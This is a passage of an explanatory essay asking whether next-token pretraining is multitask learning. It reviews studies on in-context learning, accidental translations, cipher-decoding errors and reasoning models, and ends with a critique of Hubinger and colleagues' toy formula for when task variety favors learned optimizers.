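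Sener and Koltun treat the losses as a vector, (L₁, L₂, …), instead of adding them up. One model is then better than another only if it is at least as good on every task and strictly better on at least one. Neither Model A nor Model B is better by this definition, and Sener and Koltun point out that such a pair can't be ranked without knowing the relative importance of the tasks. They look for Pareto optimal models, meaning those that no other model is better than. Their algorithm searches for a change to the shared weights that improves all the tasks at once and stops when it finds none. There are usually many Pareto optimal models, and picking one means choosing a trade-off between tasks.

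The log loss also leads to a Pareto optimal model if training finds its minimum. No other model could then do better on one task and no worse on the rest, because its weighted sum of task losses would be below the minimum. In this respect, pretraining is a special case of multi-objective optimization in which the dataset has already fixed the trade-off. However, every task loss scores a given prediction by the same rule. The two columns of losses in the table apply that rule to different text.

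### When the context does not reveal the task

So far, each context has belonged to one task. An English sentence on a web page might come before its French translation or before more English, and the words up to that point may not show which. The task is then uncertain, and the best prediction is a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ_t p(t | x) p(y | x, t)

Here x is the context, y is what comes next, p(t | x) is the probability of task t given the context, and p(y | x, t) is the best prediction if the task is t. The formula follows from the rules of probability.

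Suppose a translation follows such a sentence 2 percent of the time. The next token is "Le" in half of translations and in one of every 10,000 English continuations. The best probability for "Le" is then 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 0.0101. If "Le" appears, the probability that the page is giving a translation rises from 2 percent to 99 percent, and the best predictions for the following tokens are almost entirely French. A cue such as "TL;DR:" has the same effect on p(t | x) before the output begins.

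Tasks can conflict when they share a context, because their weights in the training mixture then affect even an ideal predictor. Suppose that translation and summarizing are equally likely after some context and never start with the same token. An ideal predictor gives each task's first tokens half the probability they would have if the task were known, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss at that point. If translation is nine times as common as summarizing, the uncertainty adds only 0.11 nats to the loss for translation but 2.3 nats for summarizing. Log loss has a separate best prediction for each context, but this gives each task its own best prediction only if the context identifies the task.

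*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies this formula to prompts that contain examples, with "latent concepts" in place of tasks. Each added example shifts the weights in the mixture toward the right concept. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) describes p(concept | prompt) as the probability of locating the concept that fits the examples. It lists how a model learns such concepts from its training text as a key challenge. The formula doesn't explain this, since it describes the best predictions and not how a network arrives at them. A network could produce the right mixture without representing any task separately.

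### Any dataset can be split

The language modeling loss can be written as a weighted sum of task losses because any average can be split into a weighted sum of averages over groups. For example, the loss of a network that labels photographs as cats or dogs is a weighted sum of its losses on indoor and outdoor photographs. It is also a weighted sum of 26 losses, one for each first letter of the photographer's surname, but this does not mean that the network has learned 26 tasks. The language modeling loss can likewise be split into losses on tokens at odd and even positions. Since the formula holds for meaningless splits as well as meaningful ones, it cannot show that pretraining on text is multitask learning in any interesting sense.

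A defender of the multitask description needs a further property that language modeling has and the cat-and-dog network lacks. Zhao, Chen and Du (2022) propose one in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*. According to earlier theory, pretraining on many tasks helps with new ones if the tasks are diverse and outnumber the dimensions of the network's internal representation, typically 768, 1,024 or 2,048. They concede that language pretraining has only a few tasks, "if not one", but propose that its many possible answers make up for this. Their example is a model that fills in hidden words by choosing from about 30,000 word pieces, which they call classes. Next-token prediction also involves choosing from a large vocabulary.

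The final layer of such a model holds one vector for each class and compares it with the representation of the context. If the vectors point in every direction of the representation space, an error in any part of the representation will worsen the prediction of some class and raise the loss. If they all lie close to a plane, the network can get everything outside that plane wrong without raising the loss, and it will do worse on a later task that needs that information. Zhao and colleagues measure the spread with the least singular value of the final layer, which is large only if the vectors extend well in every direction. A large vocabulary alone does not guarantee this spread, because the vectors for 30,000 near-synonyms could all point the same way.

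They proved that when this value is large, pretraining reduces the number of labeled examples that a new task needs. In a simplified linear case, the input has d dimensions, the representation has r, and there are n pretraining examples and m examples of the new task. The error is then on the order of √(dr²/n) + √(r/m), compared with √(d/m) without pretraining. If d and m are both 10,000, r is 100 and n is 10 billion, pretraining reduces the error from about 1 to about 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms.

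This gives a principled reason to treat the cat-and-dog network differently, since two classes cannot span hundreds of dimensions. It does not distinguish text from images in general, because a network that sorts photographs into thousands of sufficiently different classes could also satisfy the condition. The proof also assumes that one representation is ideal for both pretraining and the new task, which is close to assuming that pretraining teaches what the new task needs. The many classes produce a rich representation, but the theorem gives no reason to think that they produce different objectives, since a single log loss scores all of them.

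### How later tokens shape earlier computation

Unlike labeled photographs, text also requires predictions in sequence. GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, networks in which the computation at each token can use results from earlier tokens. The loss on the fiftieth token can therefore change what the network learns to compute at the tenth. Dividing the loss among tasks doesn't divide the computation in the same way, because what the network computes at one task's token may help it predict a later token that belongs to another task.

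Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied this by tracing where features come from. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity that tracks some property of the text. They call a feature useless at a given position if an ideal predictor of the very next token could do without it. They divided the training signal for the computation at a position into three parts, which together make up the whole gradient:

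- The direct part comes from the loss on the next token.
- The pre-cached part comes from losses on later tokens whose predictions use the results at this position.
- The shared part comes from predictions that do not use those results at all. It still has an effect because a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

In one of their artificial tasks, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. To predict the second half, a network has to track which tokens come right after an "A" during the first half, even though this doesn't help it predict the next random token. Small two-layer transformers learned the task under normal training, but they could not learn it when the researchers blocked the pre-cached part of the signal.

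They then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares on the board have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the network still represented them, though less accurately than the relevant squares. For the irrelevant squares, the estimated influence of the direct signal was indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared signals had a positive influence. So next-token prediction can train a network to represent more of the game state than the next move requires, without a separate loss.

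The effect was also large in ordinary language. On simple children's stories, small models reached a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 when the researchers blocked the pre-cached signal. Models trained with the signal blocked still represented parts of speech and other simple syntax about as well as the normally trained models, so later losses seem to matter more for other aspects of a story.

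Rofin and colleagues studied look-ahead in Gemma 2, a language model from Google, by measuring which of its features help predict tokens further ahead. The features that mattered most for later predictions, by their estimate of the pre-cached signal, contributed less to look-ahead than the others did. They concluded that look-ahead arises mainly because neighboring predictions need similar features, and not from implicit planning, in which the network works out future text in advance.

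## Whether models learn the tasks in text as tasks

Anyone can divide the log loss among tasks however they like, so the division doesn't show whether a network has learned translation, for example, as a task. Experiments can provide better evidence. If related tasks share internal features, as they did in Caruana's road network, training on one should improve performance on another. If a model learns to translate from the translations in its training text, removing them should reduce that ability more than removing other text would.

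### Nine contexts for "any"

Words such as "any" and "ever" need a context such as a negation, a question or a conditional. English speakers say "Bill didn't buy any books" but not "Bill did buy any books". In *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021) treated nine such contexts as separate tasks. They trained LSTMs, an older network design than the transformer, to predict the next word in part of the English Wikipedia, and saved a copy every 100 steps to track how quickly the networks learned each task.

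The test used pairs of sentences such as "A lady rarely ever thought that the children saw the boy", which is acceptable, and the same sentence with "sometimes" in place of "rarely", which isn't. A network got a pair right if it gave "ever" a higher probability after "A lady rarely" than after "A lady sometimes", so guessing would score 50 percent. Fully trained networks scored between 78 and 92 percent in eight of the contexts, and 62 percent in simple questions.

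Some contexts are much more common than others. Simple questions containing a word like "any" appeared 10 times per 100,000 sentences, and negations with "not" appeared 712 times. Weber and colleagues counted how many examples of each context a network was trained on before it reached 95 percent of its final score on that context. Rarer contexts needed fewer examples, with a correlation of 0.89 between frequency and examples needed. We would expect this if the networks reused what they had learned from "not any" when learning "hardly any".

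The correlation is weak evidence by itself. The researchers pointed out that by the time a network has trained on a few dozen examples of a rare context, it has also trained on a great deal of other English. The measure also makes contexts that the networks learn badly look as if they were learned quickly. For simple questions, the rarest context, 95 percent of the final score is a score of only 59 percent, which a network can reach soon after it starts doing better than chance.

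Their second experiment deals with both problems. They made nine altered copies of the training text. Each copy kept words like "any" in just one context and replaced the sentences that used them in the other eight with neutral sentences of the same length. Each copy therefore had as much English as the original, and as many examples of its one context. In seven of the nine contexts, networks trained on the original text learned faster and reached a higher score than those trained on the altered copy. The other contexts helped more when the context being tested was rarer (r = 0.76).

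The GPT-2 experiments lacked this comparison because every model learned from the same text. Here the amount of text is fixed and only its variety is reduced. The result resembles Caruana's, although no designer had chosen the tasks or given them separate losses. But the nine contexts, which include "not any" and "hardly any", are closely related. Linguists have long looked for a single property that all of them share, and a network that found it would be learning one rule from nine kinds of example. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learning one task helps with an unrelated one, such as whether learning from recipes helps a model with chess.

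### Accidental translations

Translation is clearly a task, and web pages contain translations that nobody put there to train a model. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for them in the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. One program found passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, and a second matched sentences in the two languages by meaning. About 1.4 percent of the passages were bilingual, and 0.34 percent contained at least one sentence together with its translation. The passages contained more than 30 million translated pairs in total, with thousands for every language.

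The accidental translations were good enough to train a translation system. An ordinary system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

It is harder to say which text teaches translation. The team read 100 passages that the first program had marked as mixing English and French. Only a fifth contained translations in the usual sense. In another fifth, the text in the two languages was more loosely related, for instance as a summary or paraphrase. Most of the rest contained things like foreign titles in a bibliography, people switching languages in conversation, or unrelated text on the same page.

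To measure what the translations contributed, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on samples of PaLM's data. They removed one kind of text at a time and filled the gap with other text, so every model saw the same amount. These are the BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt:

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
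|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The passages with translations made up only 0.5 percent of the sample, but removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half, which is roughly what the multitask account predicts. The larger model's score fell by less than a tenth. It still scored 17.3 with almost no foreign text, though only for languages written in the Latin alphabet. The language detector missed some foreign text, so the removal was incomplete.

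An 8-billion-parameter model can apparently learn much of the ability to translate into English without seeing translations, drawing on things like its skill at predicting English and the words European languages share. Translating out of English depended more on seeing the other language. With five examples in the prompt, the model scored 47.7 when translating into the four languages, measured by chrF, which compares short strings of characters. It scored 44.7 when the translations were removed from its training text, and 25.8 when all non-English text was removed.

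These results don't show how much PaLM itself relied on its 30 million pairs, because the researchers did not retrain it. They also thought their 8-billion-parameter models had probably seen too little text for their size. But the trend between the two sizes suggests that larger models depend less on direct demonstrations of a task.

### Phrases that follow the same pattern

In-context learning is hard for the multitask account to explain, because ordinary text seldom looks like a prompt. Few web pages list 64 verbs, each followed by its past tense, as a prompt might. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, suggested that models learn the skill from looser patterns. One of their examples is a passage about infant deaths that contains the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "Infant mortality in 2013".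 A model that uses the first phrase is more likely to predict that the second will end with a year.

They called such pairs parallel structures and found them with a test that resembles multitask learning in miniature. They took a small GPT-2 model, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase, and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token in the later phrase:

strength = ln p(last token | its context) after the step − ln p(last token | its context) before the step

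If training a model on one phrase helps it predict another, the two probably follow a common pattern. Testing every pair would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained on batches of 128 earlier phrases. The strongest pairs included repeated phrases, phrases in matching text formats and phrases with similar grammar. Some of them required knowledge, such as basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

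The team then corrupted these patterns by replacing the last token of each later phrase with a random one. They continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the corrupted text and compared them with models trained on text with the same number of randomly chosen tokens replaced. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying a sequence, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt.

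Corrupting the parallel phrases cut accuracy above chance by 51 percent on average, compared with 1.5 percent for random corruption. Accuracy fell from 17.3 to 5.1 points above chance in the smallest model, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest.

The damage was limited to the models' ability to work out from a prompt which task to do. They could still learn the tasks through training. When the researchers fine-tuned them on 128 examples of each task, the kind of corruption made almost no difference. The largest model scored 62.4 percent after losing the parallel phrases and 62.1 percent after random corruption.

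The results make it likely, but don't prove, that the models originally learned the skill from similar phrases. Chen and colleagues started with finished GPT-2 models because pretraining new ones was too expensive. In the corrupted text, a model that predicts that the second phrase will follow the pattern of the first incurs a higher loss, so the extra training may have actively suppressed a habit that the models already had.

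If the skill does come from patterns in ordinary text, it should work less well on tasks unlike anything in that text. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) found something like this. It used randomly generated language puzzles that could not have been in any model's training data, and several popular models did worse on them than simple statistical baselines.

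### When the right answer is unlikely text

A network that has learned a fixed rule should apply it to strange inputs as well as ordinary ones. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known evidence that language models often don't. "Autoregression" means next-word prediction, and the "embers" are its lingering effects on models that people use for other things.

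Many of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!", and people use it in online forums to hide spoilers. Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter what the message says. The researchers had GPT-4 decode 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They also replaced some words in each sentence with less likely ones, then shuffled the results into nonsense such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

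GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13 percent of the shuffled ones. Other mechanical tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 put reversed lists of words back in order with 97 percent accuracy when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53 percent when it was nonsense. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy fell from 83 to 2 percent.

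McCoy and colleagues explained this with Bayes' rule. For a given coded message,

p(answer | coded message) ∝ p(coded message | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor on the right is knowledge of the cipher, and the second is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. One test sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so that it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their". The odds are then 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.95, or more than ten to one, in favor of "own", the wrong word. A perfect decoder would assign zero instead of 0.01, so the likelihood of the text would make no difference.

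The researchers claimed only that GPT-4's errors look like those of a system that carries out this calculation, not that GPT-4 carries it out. GPT-4 also had much more trouble with rare tasks than with common ones of similar difficulty. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76 percent accuracy, but from the second letters with only 3 percent. It sorted words alphabetically with 80 percent accuracy and in reverse with 32 percent. Backward sorting isn't always harder, because GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82 percent accuracy in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order. In a large collection of web text, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, whereas "ascending order" and "descending order" are about equally common.

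These findings count against the strong multitask claim that a model recognizes a task and then simply performs it, but they fit a weaker version quite well. On rot-13 messages, GPT-4's answers differed from the right ones by an average of only 3.4 single-character changes. For a shift of 10, a much rarer cipher, the average was 68.4, and one answer was the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". GPT-4 had evidently learned most of the rot-13 mapping and almost none of the shift-10 mapping. Capacity limits would also lead us to expect better performance on common tasks.

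McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They asked for answers directly, although they knew that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy. They also set aside GPT-4's further training after pretraining, reasoning that pretraining is so much longer that it probably shapes a model more.

### Retests on reasoning models

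If errors like these come from next-token prediction, training with a different criterion might remove them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of o1 many of the same tests. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92 percent for the most likely answers to 47 percent for the least likely.

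The gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared in o1. For example, it formed first-letter acronyms with 100 percent accuracy and second-letter ones with 99.9 percent. Because scores that high could hide a remaining difference, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. The researchers also compared rot-13 with the rarer rot-12. On ordinary sentences, o1 did about equally well with both, but it did better on rot-13 when the answer was less likely text. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 sometimes produced far more reasoning tokens on the rare version of a task.

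Later reasoning models handle the whole family of shift ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, decoded 98.4 percent of words across all 25 possible shifts. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length first, decoded 79.5 percent with the same short instruction. o3-mini's average leaves little room for failure on the rare shifts, but the test used only common seven-letter words, so it doesn't show whether the model does worse when the answer is unlikely.

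The reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which users can read, suggests how the old bias could survive. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), R1 decoded a cipher correctly, but its reasoning repeatedly cast doubt on the answer because the output "does not make sense in English". The o1 retest had proposed a similar mechanism, in which a model that weighs several lines of reasoning may favor those that end in plausible text, even if each step of the rejected line was correct.

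Tests from 2026 show that newer models still make mistakes on mechanical tasks, but the cause is less clear. In May, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model variants to count the symbols in ever longer rows of one repeated symbol (*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*). Each model was accurate up to some length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, its answers clustered on round numbers, most often 500, even when the true count was far away. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as ordinary versions, with little or no improvement.

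Round numbers are common in text, and GPT-4 had also counted more accurately when the answer was a common number such as 30 than when it was 29. But Dai and Fan attribute the initial failure to a limited set of internal states that a model uses to keep count. In an open Google model, Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of activity that varied linearly with the count and broke down at the same length as the answers did. On this account, the probability of the text affects which wrong answer a model gives but doesn't cause it to lose count.

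*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed to reproduce many strings of zeros and ones exactly, with accuracy often well below 50 percent on longer strings. The paper attributes these errors to the way transformers encode each token's position, which makes it easy for a model to lose its place among repeated stretches. Models with a different position encoding copied much better. Bayes' rule would also predict errors here, because such strings are very unlikely text. So a failure on unlikely text may come from the network's design as well as from what the model learned through next-token prediction.

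### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Some failures have more to do with the prompt than with the model's abilities. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, in which a system reads a passage and has to supply the last word of its final sentence. GPT-2 got 52.66 percent right, far above the previous best for a language model. Most of its errors were words that could sensibly come next but could not end the sentence. When the researchers filtered out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") as a rough way of requiring a final word, accuracy rose to 63.24 percent without any change to the model's weights.

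So GPT-2 often had a suitable answer available but was doing a different task, continuing the passage. The multitask argument had predicted that a good language model would learn to infer the task, and GPT-2 seems not to have done so here, but nothing in a LAMBADA passage indicates that the next word must be the last. In ordinary text the sentence might well go on, so even an ideal predictor would give some probability to words that continue it, and the log loss favors doing so.

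Brown and colleagues tested this explanation with GPT-3 by turning the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises and giving it completed examples first. Its accuracy was 76.2 percent with no examples and 86.4 percent with several. A single example lowered it to 72.5 percent, perhaps because one exercise in an unfamiliar format isn't enough to establish the pattern. GPT-3 could therefore use the context to identify the task, but it needed more examples than a person would.

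### Teaching a task or making it easier to invoke

T0 raises the same issue on a larger scale, because Sanh and colleagues' extra training improved it even on types of task left out of that training. Developers now routinely use a similar method, called instruction tuning, to make models follow requests. The extra training could help so much either because the model had not learned the tasks in pretraining, or because it had learned them but an ordinary prompt did not bring them out.

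One way to separate these possibilities is to improve the prompt without changing the weights, as Briakou and colleagues did with the full PaLM model. Researchers usually request a translation by writing the source sentence and then the target language's English name, such as "French:". The accidental translations in PaLM's data often used the language's own name instead, as in "Français:". Using that name in the prompt raised the average score for translating out of English from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF.

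Most of the improvement came from PaLM writing in the right language more often. It did so 69 percent of the time with the English label and 97 percent with the native label. Five example translations raised the score to 50.3 with either label, so changing one word closed more than two-thirds of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with five. Only the label had changed, so PaLM must have learned to translate during pretraining, and the usual prompt had not brought out much of that ability.

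The GPT-2 models trained on corrupted phrases learned the nine tasks from fine-tuning as well as the comparison models did, but performed them much worse when prompted. This also suggests that knowing how to do a task and recognizing a request for it are partly separate skills, and that a model can learn one from text without learning the other.

Even so, we can't attribute all of T0's improvement to existing skills becoming easier to invoke. Its extra training included deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, which is good practice for one of the excluded tasks, deciding whether one sentence implies another. Since the training changed the weights, it could have taught new skills as well as brought out old ones. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would need to find the best possible prompt for the original model and see how much of T0's advantage remained.

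In other cases, a clearer request would hardly have helped. In the cipher tests, the prompt told GPT-4 which shift to undo and included an encoded example, but GPT-4 still decoded almost none of the messages that used rare shifts. It lacked the ability to produce those answers directly. Adding instructions can also lower a score. When the prompt told o3-mini to find a strategy before decoding, the model's score fell from 98.4 to 24.6 percent. *Strategy-Induct* attributes the drop to answers in the wrong format. A low score can thus mean that a model lacks an ability, misreads the request, or gives a correct answer in the wrong format.

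### Where one task ends and another begins

Tasks in text overlap more than one would expect from their names. For instance, models evidently learn much of what they need for copying a sequence from text in which nothing is copied, just as the larger translation model needed hardly any translations. Chen and colleagues corrupted parallel phrases in the training text but left intact the phrases that occur twice, which are the obvious source for learning to copy. The models' ability to copy from examples in a prompt still fell by 82 percent on average. In the second-smallest model, it fell from 29.6 points above chance to 0.6.

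In other cases models learn separately what people would treat as one task. A person who can decode messages whose letters have been shifted by one or three places in the alphabet can also decode a shift of two. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of messages with a shift of one and 76 percent with a shift of three, but only 2 percent with a shift of two. It scored above 3 percent only on shifts of one, three and thirteen, which are the most common in web text, so it had learned those three ciphers without learning the general rule.

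McCoy and colleagues found smaller divisions of this sort in Pig Latin, a children's game that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Players disagree about words that begin with a vowel, so "in" may become "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". The versions are otherwise identical. The prompt specified which one to use and gave an example, but GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 23 to 42 percent and tended to be higher for versions more common in web text.

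The boundaries between tasks can also move. A reasoning model can decode a rare cipher by writing out what each letter stands for before giving the answer, a method that *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* recommends. Each step then takes only knowledge of the alphabet and some counting, which are common in text. This may be why o3-mini could handle all 25 shifts when GPT-4 could handle three. Working step by step, rather than seeing examples of each missing cipher, turned what had behaved like 25 separate tasks into one procedure.

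The units a model learns therefore need not match the tasks people list. The nine contexts for "any" behaved partly like one task, while the 25 ciphers at first behaved like many. How much two tasks share depends on the model's size, how often the text demonstrates each task, and whether the model can work in steps. We can't tell from the length of a list of tasks in a training text whether a model needs a few general procedures or thousands of narrow ones.

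## The argument that varied tasks favor learned optimizers

A program that can search for a route through any maze does not need a stored route for each one, so one general search procedure could replace thousands of narrow ones. Hubinger and colleagues argued that the more varied a training environment is, the more likely training is to produce a model that searches. They expressed the argument as a formula, which they called a toy model, and it is precise enough to show what kind of variety the argument requires.

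### Tuning beforehand or searching on the spot

Training can build good responses into a model's weights beforehand, or it can build a model that works out a response when it meets the situation. A courier company faces a similar choice. If it has ten regular customers, it can give its drivers written directions to all ten. If it has ten thousand, it does better to teach the drivers to plan a route from a map, although the lesson takes longer than writing directions to any one address.

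Hubinger and colleagues measured both kinds of work in bits of optimization power. One bit halves the number of options, so ten bits single out one option in 1,024. They hypothesized that reaching a given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits, because something has to rule out the policies (rules for choosing what to do) that perform badly. The training program can supply these bits by selecting finely tuned weights, or the trained model can by selecting among actions as it runs.

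Developers in 2019 usually spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favored networks of tuned rules of thumb. Board games seemed to be an exception, since the best programs for chess and Go combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that search is attractive in these games because they are diverse and branching, so a player constantly meets positions nobody has seen before.

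### The formula

The formula applies to an environment made up of N instances, "each of which requires a completely distinct policy to succeed in". It assumes that training selects the amount of search, x, that gives each instance the most optimization power:

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

"Argmax over x" means the value of x that makes the expression after it as large as possible. The terms are:

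- P is the total number of bits that training supplies, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the trained model supplies in each instance through its own search.
- f(x) is the number of bits that training must spend to find a model capable of that much search.
- P − f(x) is what training has left for tuning the model's policy. Tuning for one instance is no help with another, so each instance gets only a 1/N share.

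The last x is not divided by N because the model searches for a solution to one instance at a time and can use its full power on each.

Hubinger and colleagues gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Let P be 1,000 bits, and suppose that a model able to supply 20 bits of search per instance costs 250 bits to find. Each instance then gets this many bits:

| Number of instances, N | Without search | With search |
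|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000/10 = 100 | 750/10 + 20 = 95 |
| 20 | 1,000/20 = 50 | 750/20 + 20 = 57.5 |
| 100 | 1,000/100 = 10 | 750/100 + 20 = 27.5 |

With 10 instances, finding the search procedure takes 25 bits of tuning per instance and gives back 20. With 100 instances, it takes 2.5 bits per instance and still gives back 20. Search gives a net gain when N × x is greater than f(x), which in this example means more than 12.5 instances.

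P does not appear in that condition. Ten times as much training would add the same number of bits per instance with or without search, so it wouldn't change whether search is better. More training matters only if P was less than f(x). The computation available when the model runs matters more, because it limits how large x can be.

Hubinger and colleagues again used evolution as an example. Plants respond to their surroundings with rules that natural selection tuned directly. Hubinger and colleagues argued that these rules have to be very simple, because evolution spreads its tuning over a huge range of situations. An animal with a nervous system can use what it currently sees to work out what to do, so it can behave in more complex ways and cope with places its ancestors never encountered.

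### One objective, many policies

The formula contains only one criterion of success, the base objective, which training applies to all N instances. An agent learning to find doors in mazes, for example, gets the same reward for reaching a door in every maze, even though each maze requires different turns.

This argument requires varied mappings but not varied objectives, so pretraining's single loss is no reason to think it fails for language models. It could still fail if the mappings in text are not distinct enough. Training a model on many explicit goals might separately favor learned optimizers.

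### When instances have something in common

A reader commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument that Hubinger and colleagues posted online, pointed out that few real environments consist of instances that need completely distinct policies. The reader gave the example of GPT-2, which did well on many tasks with the same prediction policy. The reader was not completely sure, but suggested that more tasks might therefore make shared training more worthwhile, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

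A small change to the formula, which Hubinger and colleagues did not make, shows how much depends on it. Let s be the share of tuning that helps in every instance at once. Each instance then gets:

s × (P − f(x)) + (1 − s) × (P − f(x))/N + x

If s is zero, this is the original formula. Suppose that half of the tuning helps everywhere and that there are 100 instances. Without search, each instance gets 500 shared bits and 5 of its own, for a total of 505. With search, it gets 375 shared bits, 3.75 of its own and 20 from the search, for a total of 398.75. Training used 250 bits to find the search, and half of those would have helped in every instance, so each instance loses about 126 bits of tuning and gains 20 from the search.

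Much less sharing than this is enough to remove the advantage of search. With 100 instances, the advantage disappears once about 7 percent of the tuning is shared. Above 8 percent, no number of instances restores it. In this version of the model, the distinctness of the instances matters more than their number.

The original formula favors search partly by assumption, because search is the only thing in it that a model can learn once and then use on every task. Many other things a network learns can be reused in the same way, such as the rules of English grammar.

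The revised formula understates the value of search by assuming that more shared tuning always helps. Suppose that only the first 100 bits of shared tuning help, and that the rest must go to individual instances. With 100 instances, a model without search gets 100 + 900/100 = 109 bits per instance, and a model with search gets 100 + 650/100 + 20 = 126.5. Search is again better, because once the model has learned what the instances have in common, any further tuning must be divided among them. The pressure toward search therefore depends on whether more training would still improve things that the instances share.

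### Counting instances and bits

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that N is somewhat vague, because people can divide an environment into instances at several levels. One environment might have the same broad features everywhere but completely random details. Another might have two very different kinds of instance with little variation within each. It is unclear which has the larger N. They suggested holding variety constant at every level except one and asking what happens as that level becomes more diverse. This works for comparing a set of ten mazes with a set of a hundred, but it doesn't give a count for web text, where an instance could be a language, a page or a single sentence.

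Bits are also hard to count. One reader of the post asked how many times gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, halves the space it searches. Someone in the thread suggested comparing all possible weight settings with those that reach at least as low a loss. If one setting in a million does as well as the trained network, training has supplied about 20 bits. Even with such a measure, the formula adds bits from training, which narrows down weight settings, to bits from the model's search, which narrows down actions, and a bit of one may not improve performance as much as a bit of the other.

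The paper also assumes that f(x), the effort needed to find a search algorithm, is nearly independent of N, because Hubinger and colleagues reasoned that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. A commenter called this "blatantly false" for anything except idealized optimizers, because practical search relies on knowledge of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, and a search that exploits this is useless on networks with loops. One author agreed that the effort would vary but expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard that optimization is to do. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the discussion ended there.

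Whether the argument works could depend on how their disagreement is resolved. If f(x) rose in proportion to N, from 250 bits for 10 instances to 500 for 20, the search would always use 25 bits per instance and give back 20. Variety would then not favor learned optimizers.

Training also has to be able to reach a model that searches. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that mostly lower the loss, but Hubinger and colleagues noted that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves. In that case, training might never find a search algorithm, even if one would greatly improve performance.

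### How distinct the tasks in text are

GPT-2's training text alone had more than 8 million web pages, but they add far fewer new mappings than inputs, because they share vocabulary, grammar and much knowledge about the world. In the experiments on translation and on words like "any", learning from one kind of text could improve a model's predictions of another. Counting every page as a separate instance would therefore make the original formula predict far too strong a pull toward search.

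The experiments with invented biographies suggest that the common lessons might eventually run out. Much of what a very large model still has to learn could be specific to a few pages, and in that case the revised formula favors search again.

But search would not help with most of those specifics. Hubinger and colleagues described a diverse environment as one where good policies take a great deal of computation to find in advance, but much less once the particular instance is known. A maze fits this description, because anyone who can see the whole maze can work out the route. The biographies don't fit it, because although the 320,000 invented people had varied birth dates, no amount of search will produce one that is in neither the context nor the weights. Much of the variety in text consists of names, dates, quotations and other things that a model has to memorize because it can't work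 them out.

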